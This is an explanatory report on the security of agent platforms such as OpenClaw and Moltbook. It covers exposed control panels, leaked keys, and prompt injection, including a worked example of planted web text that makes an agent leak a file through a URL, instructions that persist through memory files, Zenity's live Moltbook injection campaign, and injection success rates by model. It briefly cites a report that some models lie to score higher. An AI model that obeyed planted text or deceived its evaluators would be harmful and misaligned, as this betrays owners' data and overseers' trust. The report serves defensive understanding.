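# Security and fraud risks from deployed autonomous agent platforms

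## What autonomous agent platforms are and how they are run

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to choose and carry out a series of actions through software tools on behalf of an owner. The owner may be a person or a firm, and may run many agents. An agent platform is the software or service that runs agents and connects them to accounts, tools and other agents. A chatbot returns text for a person to act on, but an agent on one of these platforms can send an email, change a calendar or buy a ticket itself, often while its owner is not watching.

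Such agents reached a wide public in early 2026, mostly through OpenClaw, a free, open-source program by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger. He first published it on 24 November 2025 as Warelay, a relay for WhatsApp messages. He renamed it CLAWDIS in December and Clawdbot on 2 January 2026. Anthropic, which makes Claude, complained about its trademark, so Steinberger changed the name to Moltbot on 27 January and to OpenClaw three days later. Security reports from those weeks use whichever name was current. In February, Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a non-profit foundation would look after the project. Version 2.0 was released on 30 August 2026 and included code from 933 contributors, by OpenClaw's own count.

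### One request, step by step

Suppose an owner has connected OpenClaw to their mail and calendar, and a colleague emails to ask whether Thursday's meeting can move to Friday at ten.

*Gmail PubSub triggers*, a page of OpenClaw's manual, describes a set-up for getting email to the agent. Google notifies a small watcher program, which forwards the message to the gateway, the part of OpenClaw that receives messages, passes them to the model and controls access to tools. OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* describes the gateway as a single long-running process that holds the connections to WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Signal and the other chat services through which owners talk to their agents. By default, the gateway accepts connections only from programs on its own machine.

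OpenClaw's *Agent loop* describes the loop that follows. The gateway finds the session (the running conversation the message belongs to) and queues the job so that two runs do not alter the same session at once. OpenClaw then assembles the prompt from its own base instructions, a list of available skills, the owner's instruction files and the email, and sends it to a language model the owner has chosen. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) lists models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek among the options, and they are interchangeable.

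The model can only produce text, so it cannot change the calendar directly. Instead, it writes tool calls, which are structured requests that name a tool and specify its settings. In this example, the model might first call a tool to fetch Friday's appointments. OpenClaw checks that the request has the right form, runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation. The result shows a gap at ten, so the model produces a second call to move the meeting and a third to answer the colleague. When the model makes no more calls, OpenClaw sends its closing text to the owner and saves the exchange. Because OpenClaw's check covers only the form of a request, a well-formed request to delete every appointment would also pass it. Other controls, such as permission rules, would have to stop that request. The time limit offers little protection, since the default for each attempt by a model is 48 hours.

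The project's developers advise against giving incoming mail this much power. They recommend a separate agent that only reads and summarises messages, inside a sandbox (a walled-off environment) without access to files, the web or the command line. The owner would read the summary and then ask the main agent to move the meeting. The manual calls sending mail straight to a more capable agent "a security decision". The agent is useful here only if it acts on the colleague's request, which is text from an outsider. But if it follows the requests in its inbox, anyone who has the address could steer it.

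### Memory, skills, passwords and the timer

A language model retains nothing from one call to the next. Whatever it is to "know" about its owner has to be in the prompt each time, and OpenClaw therefore keeps a folder of plain text files, the workspace, from which it fills the prompt. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* gives the main ones:

| File | Contents | When it enters the prompt |
|---|---|---|
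| SOUL.md | Persona, tone, boundaries | Every session |
| AGENTS.md | Operating rules, priorities, how to use memory | Every session |
| USER.md | The owner's preferences, relationships and current projects | Every session |
| MEMORY.md | Lasting facts and decisions | Private sessions with the owner only |
| Daily logs | Running notes, one file per day | Today's and yesterday's, as a recommended habit |

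If USER.md records that the owner takes no calls before eleven, the agent in the example might offer the colleague eleven instead of ten. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of OpenClaw agents, identifies AGENTS.md as the primary file governing behaviour. An agent can edit its own workspace files, which is how it picks up its owner's habits, but a harmful sentence saved in those files can also come back in later sessions.

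*Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) sorts this stored material into three groups: identity (who the agent is), knowledge (what it has learned) and capability (what it can do). Identity and knowledge affect the agent only through the model, which reads them as text. Capability files may contain programs that run directly on the owner's computer, with no model inspecting them first. OpenClaw describes the workspace as the agent's default working folder, "not a hard sandbox", and agents can work outside it.

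An agent's capabilities come mostly from skills, which are add-ons made of written instructions, often with code, that teach it a task such as operating a particular calendar program. Owners use skills because a general model lacks knowledge of their particular tools, and writing a page of instructions is far easier than changing OpenClaw's code. To save space, the prompt includes only each skill's name, description and location, according to OpenClaw's *Skills*. Owners can write skills or install them from ClawHub, a public registry that had passed 40,000 entries by April 2026, according to *ASTELD* (2026), a paper that classifies agent designs. Malicious skills have turned up, and the manual advises owners to treat other people's skills as untrusted code and read them before use.

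An agent must also be able to log in to services without its owner present, for example to change a calendar overnight. OpenClaw therefore stores passwords and tokens (strings of characters that a service accepts in place of a password). OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* lists where they are kept on disk. One folder can hold the WhatsApp login, the tokens for the gateway and connected services, the credentials for model provider accounts, and transcripts of private conversations. The developers advise owners to assume that anything in that folder may be secret, to restrict who can open it, and to encrypt the whole disk. A thief who obtains the folder's contents could gain access to most of what the agent can reach.

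The heartbeat is a timer that wakes an agent at intervals so that it can act without waiting for a message. In the original design, which OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* documents, the timer fired every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some Anthropic logins. Each heartbeat prompted the model to read a checklist called HEARTBEAT.md and follow it strictly. A sample checklist has the agent look for urgent unread email every half hour and scan the calendar every two hours. If nothing needed attention, the model replied with a fixed code word, which OpenClaw discarded without showing the owner. Newer versions have replaced the checklist file with an ordinary scheduled job named "Proactive check". According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, first-time set-up creates this job, which still runs every 30 minutes unless the model provider supplies another interval.

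The heartbeat's default session and its cost both matter for security. By default, it runs in the agent's main session, so whatever the agent reads during a heartbeat enters the same session as the owner's private conversation. A run that carries the full conversation can use about 100,000 tokens (here meaning the word fragments that providers charge for), and a heartbeat every half hour adds up to 48 runs a day. The older manual page suggests using a cheaper model to save money, but the page on Gmail urges owners to use the best model they can get for inboxes that strangers can write to. An owner whose heartbeat checks email therefore has to choose between saving money and using a stronger model.

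### Running an agent at home or renting one

OpenClaw's developers designed it for one person and that person's machine. Its security guidance assumes one trusted operator for each gateway and warns that the software does not isolate hostile users who share an agent from one another. In a shared Slack workspace, anyone allowed to message the agent can make it use its tools. OpenClaw's *Security* says that, by default, most chat channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code, which the owner must approve before the agent processes the sender's messages. Some other defaults are looser. Container versions open the gateway to the network, and an agent with the messaging tool can write across conversations and chat services. Agents under one gateway can also hand work to each other unless the owner turns that off.

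The owner of a self-run agent picks the model, can read every file and must install every fix. Keeping up with fixes can be demanding. Before version 2.0, the project shipped 106 releases in 230 days, or roughly one every two days, so an owner who ignored updates for two weeks could be about six versions behind.

With hosted agents, such as Meta's Muse, OpenAI's Dots and Instinct's agent, a company does that work. Customers have no gateway to leave open and no updates to install. They also have much less control over how the agent works, and a fix or a bad default can reach every customer at once. The two models increasingly overlap. Tencent and Z.ai have announced services built on OpenClaw, and OpenClaw 2.0 added cloud sessions that several people can share.

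### How many agents there are

Counts of agents vary enormously depending on what people count as an agent. *Agents Unleashed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenClaw drew 2 million visitors and "millions of installations" within days of taking off in late January 2026, but an installation may have been run only once. By 2 March, some 247,000 people had starred the project on GitHub, the site that hosts its code, though starring a project is more like bookmarking it than using it. None of these figures measures how many agents are working on a given day, and that number could be far lower than any of them.

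The gap is easiest to see on Moltbook, an internet forum for agents that the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched on 28 January 2026. It looks like an ordinary discussion site, with threads sorted into topic groups called "submolts", but its rules allow only agents to post, comment and vote, while humans can only read. An owner sets up an agent, usually on OpenClaw, and the agent registers through the site's API, which identifies it by a key. The owner then claims the agent by posting a message on X. Schlicht says agents then return about every 30 minutes, which is also OpenClaw's default heartbeat interval.

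Moltbook, the best-known meeting place for agents run by different people, launched with no way to tell whether a poster was an agent. People still dispute how much of its most famous material humans wrote or dictated. In its first week, the site also left open a database that let outsiders take over any agent on it. In February it added a puzzle that language models solve faster than people do, but a person can have a model solve it. Meta, the company behind Muse, bought the site on 10 March 2026 for an undisclosed sum and brought its team into Meta's Superintelligence Labs.

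Moltbook reported 2,895,874 registered agents on 6 June 2026, of which 206,839, or about 7 per cent, were "human-verified", presumably meaning that their owners had completed the claim. The site's internal records from February showed 1.5 million registered agents belonging to about 17,000 owners, an average of about 88 each. A large group of agents on Moltbook may therefore belong to far fewer people, and even a verified agent may have posted once and never returned.

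### Where a harm comes from

Suppose the agent in the example moves the meeting and then forwards a month of the owner's correspondence to a stranger. The colleague's email might have contained a hidden instruction. The owner might have written a careless instruction or installed a skill that copies mail. Another agent might have asked for the messages. The owner's loss is the same in each case, but the remedy depends on the cause, and causes are harder to separate when there are thousands of agents. If thousands of agents post much the same thing on a forum every half hour, they can look like a movement, even though a default timer and a shared model might explain all of it.

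A common claim is that configuration and incentives are enough to explain the harms from these platforms, without genuine coordination among agents. Configuration means the default settings, permissions, instruction files, installed skills and site rules in place before an agent acts. An incentive is what a person, firm or agent gains or loses by an action, including losses that fall on others. Coordination means that agents adjust their actions to one another towards a shared aim, by exchanging messages or watching each other. Each case needs evidence to show whether outsiders, owners, configuration and incentives, or coordinated agents caused the harm.

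## Exposed control panels, unsafe settings and leaked keys

The simplest way to misuse someone else's agent is to open its control panel. OpenClaw's gateway serves this panel as a web page where the owner can talk to the agent and change its settings. A stranger who loads the page and gets past the login can do the same. In early 2026, security companies found tens of thousands of these panels on the open internet.

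### How a private assistant becomes public

Any program that accepts network connections listens on one or more addresses. A gateway that listens on 127.0.0.1, called loopback or localhost, accepts connections only from programs on the same computer. One that listens on 0.0.0.0 accepts connections through all of the computer's network interfaces. If that computer is a laptop at home, the router usually still blocks outsiders, but a rented cloud server with a public address is open to anyone on the internet unless a firewall blocks them.

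*OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, written by Cruz for the security-ratings company Bitsight, describes an impatient owner who sets up the agent on a cheap rented server so that it is available from anywhere. The owner picks the "LAN" option, which makes the gateway listen on every interface. The panel then doesn't work, because its connection is unencrypted and the browser blocks the check the gateway uses to recognise approved devices. The error message suggests using a private network or a browser on the server itself, but it also names a setting, allowInsecureAuth, that turns the device check off. With that setting on, only a password or token protects the panel, and OpenClaw set no minimum strength for it, accepting even the single letter "a".

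Other owners put the gateway behind a reverse proxy, a web server that takes connections from the internet and passes them to a program on the same machine. The gateway still listens only on loopback, and every visitor appears to be local. According to *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* (2026), a review of OpenClaw's code, the gateway skipped authentication on loopback by design because its developers trusted the local machine. A badly configured proxy could therefore give strangers the owner's access without a password.

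Published instructions can also make the settings less secure. A quick-start guide from E2B, which hosts isolated environments for agents, enables allowInsecureAuth, disables device checks and makes the gateway listen on every network interface. If the owner supplies no token, the sample code uses "my-gateway-token", which anyone can read in the guide. The isolation protects the owner's computer, but not the accounts and keys the owner gives the agent.

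*ASTELD* reports that OpenClaw kept those keys as plain text in two kinds of configuration file instead of using the operating system's protected password store. *Beyond the Hype*, from the security-ratings company SecurityScorecard, describes users who uploaded configuration files to public code repositories with the keys still inside. Deleting such a file does not remove the key from the repository's history, so the owner has to cancel the key and get a new one.

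Keeping the gateway on loopback, so that it listens only locally, does not stop every attack either. Until a fix on 29 January 2026, an attacker could steal the gateway's token from an owner who clicked a malicious link. The owner's browser ran on the same machine, so it could reach the gateway on the attacker's behalf.

### The dispute over the default setting

Responsibility for an exposed panel depends partly on OpenClaw's default settings, and two companies gave conflicting accounts of them. Censys, which runs a search engine for internet-connected machines, says in *OpenClaw in the Wild* that the gateway listens locally by default. SecurityScorecard said that it listens on all interfaces "out of the box", and Techzine repeated the claim in *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable*.

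The two descriptions apply to different installations. OpenClaw's configuration reference lists loopback as the gateway's default, and the code review found the same default in the February 2026 version. If someone installs OpenClaw directly on a computer and keeps the default settings, other machines cannot open its control panel.

In a Docker installation, the gateway runs inside a container with its own private network, where 127.0.0.1 means the container itself. Even a browser on the host computer couldn't reach a gateway listening only on that address, so OpenClaw's Docker set-up script defaults to "lan", and its manual Docker instructions set the same value. Docker then connects the gateway's port to a port on the host, normally on all of the host's interfaces. OpenClaw's documentation warns that this traffic may bypass the host's usual firewall rules. An owner could run the official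 script on a cloud server, switch on a firewall and still leave the panel open to strangers.

SecurityScorecard was wrong about direct installations and largely right about Docker. A direct installation is exposed only if the owner changed a setting or added a proxy, perhaps by following a guide. A Docker installation can be exposed with its default settings if the machine has a public address. The published counts do not separate the two kinds of installation, so it is unclear from them how much of the exposure came from each.

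The password requirement makes the Docker default less dangerous, at least in newer versions. The code review found that the gateway would not start beyond loopback without a token or password, a check that the developers had tightened on 26 January. Cruz notes that older versions could run without any authentication, an option removed in the first release under the OpenClaw name. Many owners had not installed that release. SecurityScorecard read the titles of 23,505 active panels and found that 78 per cent still used the earlier names, Clawdbot or Moltbot.

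### What an intruder controls

An intruder gains whatever access the owner has given the agent. According to SecurityScorecard, this includes stored passwords and tokens, browser profiles, and the SSH keys that open other servers. The intruder may also be able to message the owner's contacts on WhatsApp or Telegram, act on websites where the browser is logged in, and read the agent's notes about the owner's life. Intruders can use scheduled jobs and the heartbeat to keep their access, since both can run their instructions again later.

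MITRE (2026), an American research organisation that catalogues attack techniques, documented a January case in which a researcher found hundreds of exposed control panels. The researcher read credentials from a configuration and gained root access (the highest level of control) inside a container, without needing a malicious email or add-on.

According to the code review, however, an exposed gateway does not automatically let a stranger run commands. OpenClaw asked for human approval by default, and a container limits which files are accessible. But these safeguards give less protection once someone controls the gateway. Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) explain in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* that the gateway itself manages the approval requests, and that a compromised gateway exposes every component connected through it.

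### How many panels were exposed

Companies published very different totals for exposed OpenClaw instances within a few weeks. Censys and Bitsight did their own counts. SecurityScorecard first reported 40,214 instances, and The Register's *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster* soon gave a much higher figure from the same company. A later number often attributed to Censys comes from CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026). CyberDesserts, a security publication, ran that search itself on Censys data.

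| Date in 2026 | Source | Count | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | 21,639 | Pages titled "Moltbot Control" or "clawdbot Control" |
| 27 January to 8 February | Cruz | More than 30,000 | Distinct instances across daily scans of one port |
| 9 February | SecurityScorecard | 40,214 | Matches for the panel's browser icon |
| February | SecurityScorecard | More than 135,000 | Continuously updated scanning |
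| 31 March | CyberDesserts | 63,070 | Censys's software label on four ports, recent scans only |

The counts differ partly because the number of instances grew. Censys saw it rise from about 1,000 to more than 21,000 in under a week. The methods also measured different things. Bitsight's total includes machines that may have been online for only a day, and it covers only OpenClaw's usual port. Censys's January search looked for the two older product names and would have missed a panel titled "OpenClaw Control".

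Counts of recognisable control panels agree fairly well. SecurityScorecard's search by page title found 24,034, close to Censys's figure, and 23,505 of its icon matches showed an active panel. Cyera's *The OpenClaw Security Saga* found 24,478 distinct servers through Shodan, another search engine for connected machines. A figure in the low twenty thousands around the start of February therefore has better support than any of the larger ones.

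SecurityScorecard's higher totals are harder to check. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that the 40,214 instances sat on 28,663 addresses, but the company's post gives 1,644 addresses for the icon method in one passage and 4,574 in another. Its breakdown of those 4,574 addresses by hosting company adds up to 7,122. Some of these figures may describe different stages of the work, but the post does not explain the differences. A security practitioner at the Defenders Initiative also doubted that the company's live dashboard described its data correctly.

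CyberDesserts compared the earlier count of 135,000 with its own March count of 63,070 and concluded that exposure had fallen by about 53 per cent. That conclusion is unreliable because the counts come from two companies' different scanning systems. The March count is almost three times Censys's January count, although that comparison also mixes two search methods. Owners may well have closed many panels after the February warnings, but these totals are not enough to establish that.

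The claim of 500,000 exposed instances, which appears in *ASTELD*, comes from one interview. According to Claw Times, Etay Maor of the network-security company Cato Networks looked up OpenClaw on Censys while talking to VentureBeat and announced "almost half a million". He said he had seen 230,000 the week before. nextcoreenews (2026) dates the lookup to 24 March, a week before CyberDesserts found 63,070 on the same search engine. Without Maor's search terms, nobody can tell what he counted, so the figure is not a usable estimate of exposed agents.

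Counts with documented methods seem to stop in the spring. By June, fanweixiao's *OpenClaw Security Exposure Watchboard* listed 605,904 public instances, but it gave no clear method and promoted a commercial security service alongside the number. That figure is poor evidence of how many panels remain exposed in late 2026.

### Exposed and compromised machines

These totals count exposed instances, not break-ins. Penligent's *Over 220,000 OpenClaw Instances Exposed to the Internet* notes that "exposed" can mean a port that answers, a panel with weak access control or software with a known flaw. Most of the panels that Censys could reach still required a token. SecurityScorecard initially judged that 12,812 of the 40,214 instances it counted could be completely taken over through known flaws.

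SecurityScorecard also linked 549 instances to earlier breaches. It explained that this means the organisation hosting the agent appears in older breach records, so an agent on a large cloud service could qualify even if nobody had tampered with it. But Infosecurity Magazine treated the figure as a sign that attackers were already at work. A later version of the post raised the number to 53,300. A jump that large looks more like a change in how the company matched records than a wave of attacks on agents.

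There is better evidence that attackers were looking for targets. Cruz quotes operators of a honeypot, a decoy machine that records attacks, who saw the first probes within minutes. The more skilled attackers ignored the language model and tried to bypass the gateway's login. Another honeypot, described by the SANS Internet Storm Center, recorded 52 requests between 10 March and 13 April from someone searching for files belonging to OpenClaw and other AI tools. CyberDesserts reports that on 31 March the monitoring company GreyNoise saw 9,993 addresses scanning OpenClaw's usual port and classed 3,282 of them as malicious. Other software can use that port too, so some of the scans may have had other targets.

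### What the reported flaws have in common

An exposed panel is a more serious risk when the software behind it has flaws. Suwansathit and colleagues sorted 470 security advisories (notices of individual flaws), filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026, by the part of the system affected.

The gateway's connection layer had the most advisories, with 121 (25.7 per cent), of which 54 were of high or critical severity. The code that receives messages from chat services followed with 119 (25.3 per cent). A recurring mistake in that code was that OpenClaw identified approved contacts by details that senders could change on the chat service, so an outsider might pass for an approved contact.

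Another 77 advisories (16.4 per cent) concerned the rules about which commands an agent may run. OpenClaw compared the text of a command with an approved list, so attackers could get a forbidden command through by writing it differently, for instance by abbreviating an option. A further 69 (14.7 per cent) concerned how tool calls pass from the model to the tools.

Only one of the 470 advisories concerned communication between agents. That fits the view that most harm needs no coordination, since an outsider can exploit nearly all of these flaws with a single agent. But researchers write advisories about defects in code, so they might have nothing to report if agents organised among themselves while their software worked as designed. Suwansathit and colleagues also attribute the low number to how new this kind of attack is.

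Steinberger, in OpenClaw's *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, counts 1,309 advisories between 10 January and 30 April. The project had published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. It rejected 95 of the 109 reports marked critical. Some reports described only an agent running commands, which is its purpose. However, the project has an interest in a low count, and its maintainers decide which reports are valid. Even the 535 published advisories are a lot for an owner to keep up with in under four months.

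In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email, ...* (October 2026), Akhond, Khatun and Uddin studied security concerns that users and developers had reported. They searched more than 25,000 Reddit posts and 358 issues labelled as security-related on OpenClaw's GitHub page, and kept the 162 posts and 180 issues that described concrete concerns. A report could include several weaknesses, as in one Reddit post that described an open gateway, a disabled sandbox, plain-text passwords and poor logging.

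The reports contained 521 instances of weakness. Access control failures made up 35.3 per cent, exposure of sensitive data 18.4 per cent, injection 16.7 per cent, and unsafe execution, including untrusted add-ons, 11.7 per cent. Injection covers both prompt injection, in which an agent obeys text planted by an outsider, and ordinary failures to check input. Akhond and colleagues did not test whether anyone could exploit the weaknesses, so the percentages describe what people reported, and worries popular on Reddit may be overrepresented. The two studies used different material, but both found problems mostly where the software decides whom to trust.

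### The Moltbook database leak

An owner who secured their own gateway could still lose control of an account through someone else's mistake. This happened on Moltbook, a forum for agents, in its first week. The cloud-security company Wiz and the news site 404 Media reported that the site's database was open to outsiders.

Roytburg (2026), in *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook*, reports Wiz's finding that anyone on the internet could read from and write to Moltbook's database without logging in. The exposed records included over 35,000 email addresses, thousands of private messages, and the API keys that 1.5 million agents used to log in to the site. A thief with one of these keys could post under the agent's name, but the key alone did not give access to the owner's computer. Some private messages also contained complete credentials for other services, including OpenAI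 keys, which a thief could have used at the owner's expense.

The figure of about 17,000 human owners also comes from the database. Gal Nagli of Wiz concluded that the site consisted largely of "humans operating fleets of bots". The records support the point about ownership, but they do not show how much any owner directed what the agents wrote.

Write access was probably the more dangerous part. Wiz's researchers confirmed that they could alter live posts, and agents with access to their owners' files and passwords read those posts automatically. An attacker could have put an instruction for agents into a popular thread. Roytburg writes that millions of agents might have acted on such a post, but this is an upper limit at best, since there were 1.5 million registrations and many of those agents may have been inactive. Roytburg reports no case of a criminal using this attack.

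Moltbook's operators fixed the leak quickly after Wiz reported it. The cause was a setting on the site's own server, so the agents' owners could not have corrected it. Posts from that week are also weaker evidence of how agents behave, because an outsider could have written or changed any of them.

### OpenClaw's settings after version 2.0

Much of OpenClaw's hardening came before version 2.0. Steinberger reports that by the spring of 2026 the developers had fixed authentication bugs and sandbox escapes, and had moved functions out of the core program so that there was less to attack. They had also begun to replace stored secrets with references, which keeps the secrets themselves out of prompts, logs and transcripts.

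The September manual, from just after the August release of 2.0, still lists separate defaults for direct and Docker installations. A gateway that listens beyond loopback will not start unless the owner has configured authentication. The bare container image does not publish a port on the host, so whether other machines can reach the gateway depends on how the owner runs the container. In its security guidance, OpenClaw recommends a private network for remote access and tells owners never to put an unauthenticated gateway on 0.0.0.0.

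In a spring post, Steinberger described sandboxing as optional and told companies and groups to turn it on. He also criticised *Agents of Chaos* for testing agents with broad access, disabled guardrails and no sandbox, and for presenting the results as what ordinary users get. His objection about the guardrails is fair, but ordinary users who kept the default settings had no sandbox either.

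## How text an agent reads becomes an order it obeys

A strong gateway password keeps strangers out of an agent's control panel, but it doesn't control what the agent reads. Anyone can send an email, publish a web page or post on a forum, and an agent that reads the text may act on it. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in such material to get the agent to treat it as an order, which requires neither a login nor a flaw in OpenClaw's code.

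The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which users get a model to produce something its maker forbids. A jailbreak mostly embarrasses the maker, whereas the victim of a prompt injection is the agent's owner, who may only have asked for a summary of a web page.

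### Why a model has no firm boundary between data and instructions

Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the database its command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never runs the text. A language model has no such separate channel. It receives the base instructions, the workspace files, the owner's request and the stranger's email as one sequence of tokens. A developer can label the email as outside material, but the labels are tokens too, and the model learned how to respond to them in training. More training can make that response more reliable, but software still doesn't enforce it the way it enforces a file permission.

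If developers trained a model to ignore every instruction in the material it reads, the agent couldn't act on a colleague's request to move a meeting. The model has to judge whether the agent's owner would want the request carried out, and much of its evidence is text that the sender wrote.

Filters have the same difficulty. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes tests of PromptGuard, a tool that discards any email or document it flags. In one test, PromptGuard stopped most injections but also discarded material the agent needed, and the agent finished the user's task only 16.19 per cent of the time.

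Models also give different answers to the same input, so an injection that fails on one run may work on the next. An owner who tests an attack once and sees it fail therefore has little evidence that the agent will resist it later.

### From a planted sentence to a leaked file

Suppose an owner asks an agent to compare three hotels near a conference, and an attacker controls one hotel's web page. Near the bottom of the page, in type too small for a person to notice, the attacker tells AI assistants that a proper comparison requires details from a certain file on the reader's computer. In this example, the file is a packing list, so exposing it would not harm the owner.

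The model first calls a tool to fetch the page. OpenClaw runs the call and adds the page's text to the conversation. The model receives the words without their type size, so the planted sentence, tiny on the screen, looks much like the ones about breakfast and parking. If the model treats that sentence as part of the job, it next calls a tool to read the packing list. The call has the right form, so OpenClaw runs it and adds the list to the conversation.

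The planted text also gives a web address where the hotel supposedly checks availability. The model calls a tool to open that address with the list's contents added to the end. The attacker's server logs every address that visitors request, so the attacker now has the list. The model then finishes its comparison and gives the owner a useful answer about hotels. An owner who reads only that answer has no reason to check the transcript, which would show the extra calls.

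The security company PromptArmor demonstrated a very similar attack in 2025 against Antigravity, Google's programming tool. Willison writes in *21 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* that the planted text was in one-pixel type on a web page offering an integration guide. The Gemini model collected credentials and code from the user's workspace, then used a browser agent to send them to a malicious site.

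### The three conditions for theft

Willison argues that an agent is open to this kind of theft when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. The hotel example needs all three. Without access to the owner's files, the agent would have had no packing list to read. If it could open only pages the owner had written, the attacker would have had nowhere to put the sentence. If it could not contact outside addresses, it might have read the list into the conversation, but the list would have stayed there.

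Removing one condition is harder than it sounds. An email account alone can meet all three, since it holds private messages, accepts text from strangers and can send replies. An agent can also leak data without sending a message. It may load an image from a web address that contains the stolen text, or give the owner a link that transmits the text when clicked.

Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found such attacks by mid-2025, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The vendors fixed most of them quickly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave rather than by training the model to recognise the attack. That works when one company controls the whole product. An OpenClaw owner who connects a mail account, a browser and a folder of documents has assembled the combination themselves, and no vendor can block that route for them.

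The conditions describe data theft, but an injected agent that can delete files or make payments may also harm its owner without sending out private information. OpenClaw advises having a separate, sandboxed agent read incoming mail. This limits both kinds of harm, though a planted instruction might still end up in the summary the main agent receives.

### Instructions that return through memory

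The hotel attack ends when the conversation does. It could last much longer if the planted sentence led the agent to save something in its workspace, for example a note in USER.md that the owner likes travel plans copied to a certain address. OpenClaw loads that file in every session. When the owner asks for help with a train journey a week later, the model reads the note along with the owner's real preferences and sends a copy of the plans to the attacker. The attack no longer depends on the hotel page, which the attacker may have deleted by then.

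Memory also changes how the text appears to the model. The sentence was recognisable as outside material on the web page, but USER.md is a file for recording what the owner wants. An owner who keeps web browsing and private documents in separate sessions can lose the benefit of doing so, because both sessions load the same file. A heartbeat can also trigger the saved instruction when nobody has asked the agent for anything.

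Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* refers to the company's earlier demonstration that an injection against OpenClaw could install a lasting backdoor without the owner clicking on anything, and could then compromise the whole machine.

Moltbook's own design gives text from outside a similar standing. Its skill encourages agents to add the site to their heartbeat, fetch a file of instructions from it about every 30 minutes and follow them. Zenity Labs found only harmless suggestions there, such as checking messages and browsing posts. But whoever controls that file can change what the agents read at their next check. (Skills can carry injections as well.)

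### Injections on Moltbook and the wider web

Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, estimated that 2.6 per cent of Moltbook content contained injections. The site's instructions had agents fetch the 15 newest posts at a time, so if injections were spread evenly, about a third of those batches would contain at least one. The estimate does not measure how many agents obeyed them.

To find out how many would, Zenity Labs published Moltbook posts linking to a page it controlled, which logged each visitor's internet address. It was hard to get the posts seen because cryptocurrency spam arrived every few seconds in the largest topic group and could push a post out of the 15 newest within a minute. The team set up multiple accounts, varied the wording to avoid suspension for duplicate posts, and had its accounts vote for one another's posts. One post received 35 upvotes, 14 of them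 from Zenity's own accounts.

Before the live campaign, the team tested drafts on its own agents, which ran GPT-5.2 and Claude models. The agents largely ignored simple injections and skipped or voted down posts that looked like spam. Open questions, stories about an investigation, and posts about heartbeats and skills did better. The final posts promoted a fictitious "agent mesh" that would help agents work together.

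In under a week, the page recorded more than 1,600 visits from over 1,000 internet addresses in more than 70 countries. Zenity counts each address as an agent, but this is approximate because one agent can change address and several can share one. In its conclusion, the company refers to "hundreds" of agents. Nobody knows how many agents saw the posts and didn't open the link, so the test's success rate is unknown.

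Following a link is also a much smaller step than handing over a file, and many owners would not mind their agents doing it. The experiment is good evidence that a stranger can get agents around the world to open a page the stranger chose, which is how the hotel attack starts. We do not know whether the same agents would then have leaked anything.

Documented harm from prompt injection is scarcer than demonstrations of it. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that OWASP, a non-profit organisation that ranks software risks, again put prompt injection first in its 2026 list for language models. The number of known incidents may be low partly because the attack is hard to notice, since the agent can finish its task normally and the owner may never read the transcript.

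### How often injections succeed against current models

An attack's success rate depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen. Without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6 per cent of cases without the safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them. In a restricted coding environment, none of the 200 attempts against the same model succeeded.

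If each attempt had an independent 17.8 per cent chance of success, attackers would have succeeded in about 98 per cent of cases by the twentieth. The measured rate was lower, evidently because some test situations resisted repeated attacks while others gave way early.

Newer models resist these attacks much better. The Decoder reports that in a test by the security company Gray Swan, which allowed 15 attempts, attackers' success rate was 5.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0 per cent against Opus 5. In Anthropic's browser test, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's October result for attacks hidden in outside content, which implies a failure rate of about 2.9 per cent. The same model resisted 99.99 per cent of direct attacks, but an agent that reads a stranger's email is exposed to indirect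 ones.

The most recent independent comparison is Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* report results for models from Google, Nvidia and the Chinese company Moonshot.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Attacks that succeeded | Reported by |
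|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan injection test | 15 | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's test of indirect attacks | Single score | About 2.9% | Cross |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan tracker | 15 | 2.3% | iAfrica |
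| Gemini 4 Carbon | Gray Swan tracker | 15 | 2.5% | iAfrica |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Gray Swan tracker | 15 | 64.7% | Fakti.bg |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan tracker | 15 | 94.3% | iAfrica |

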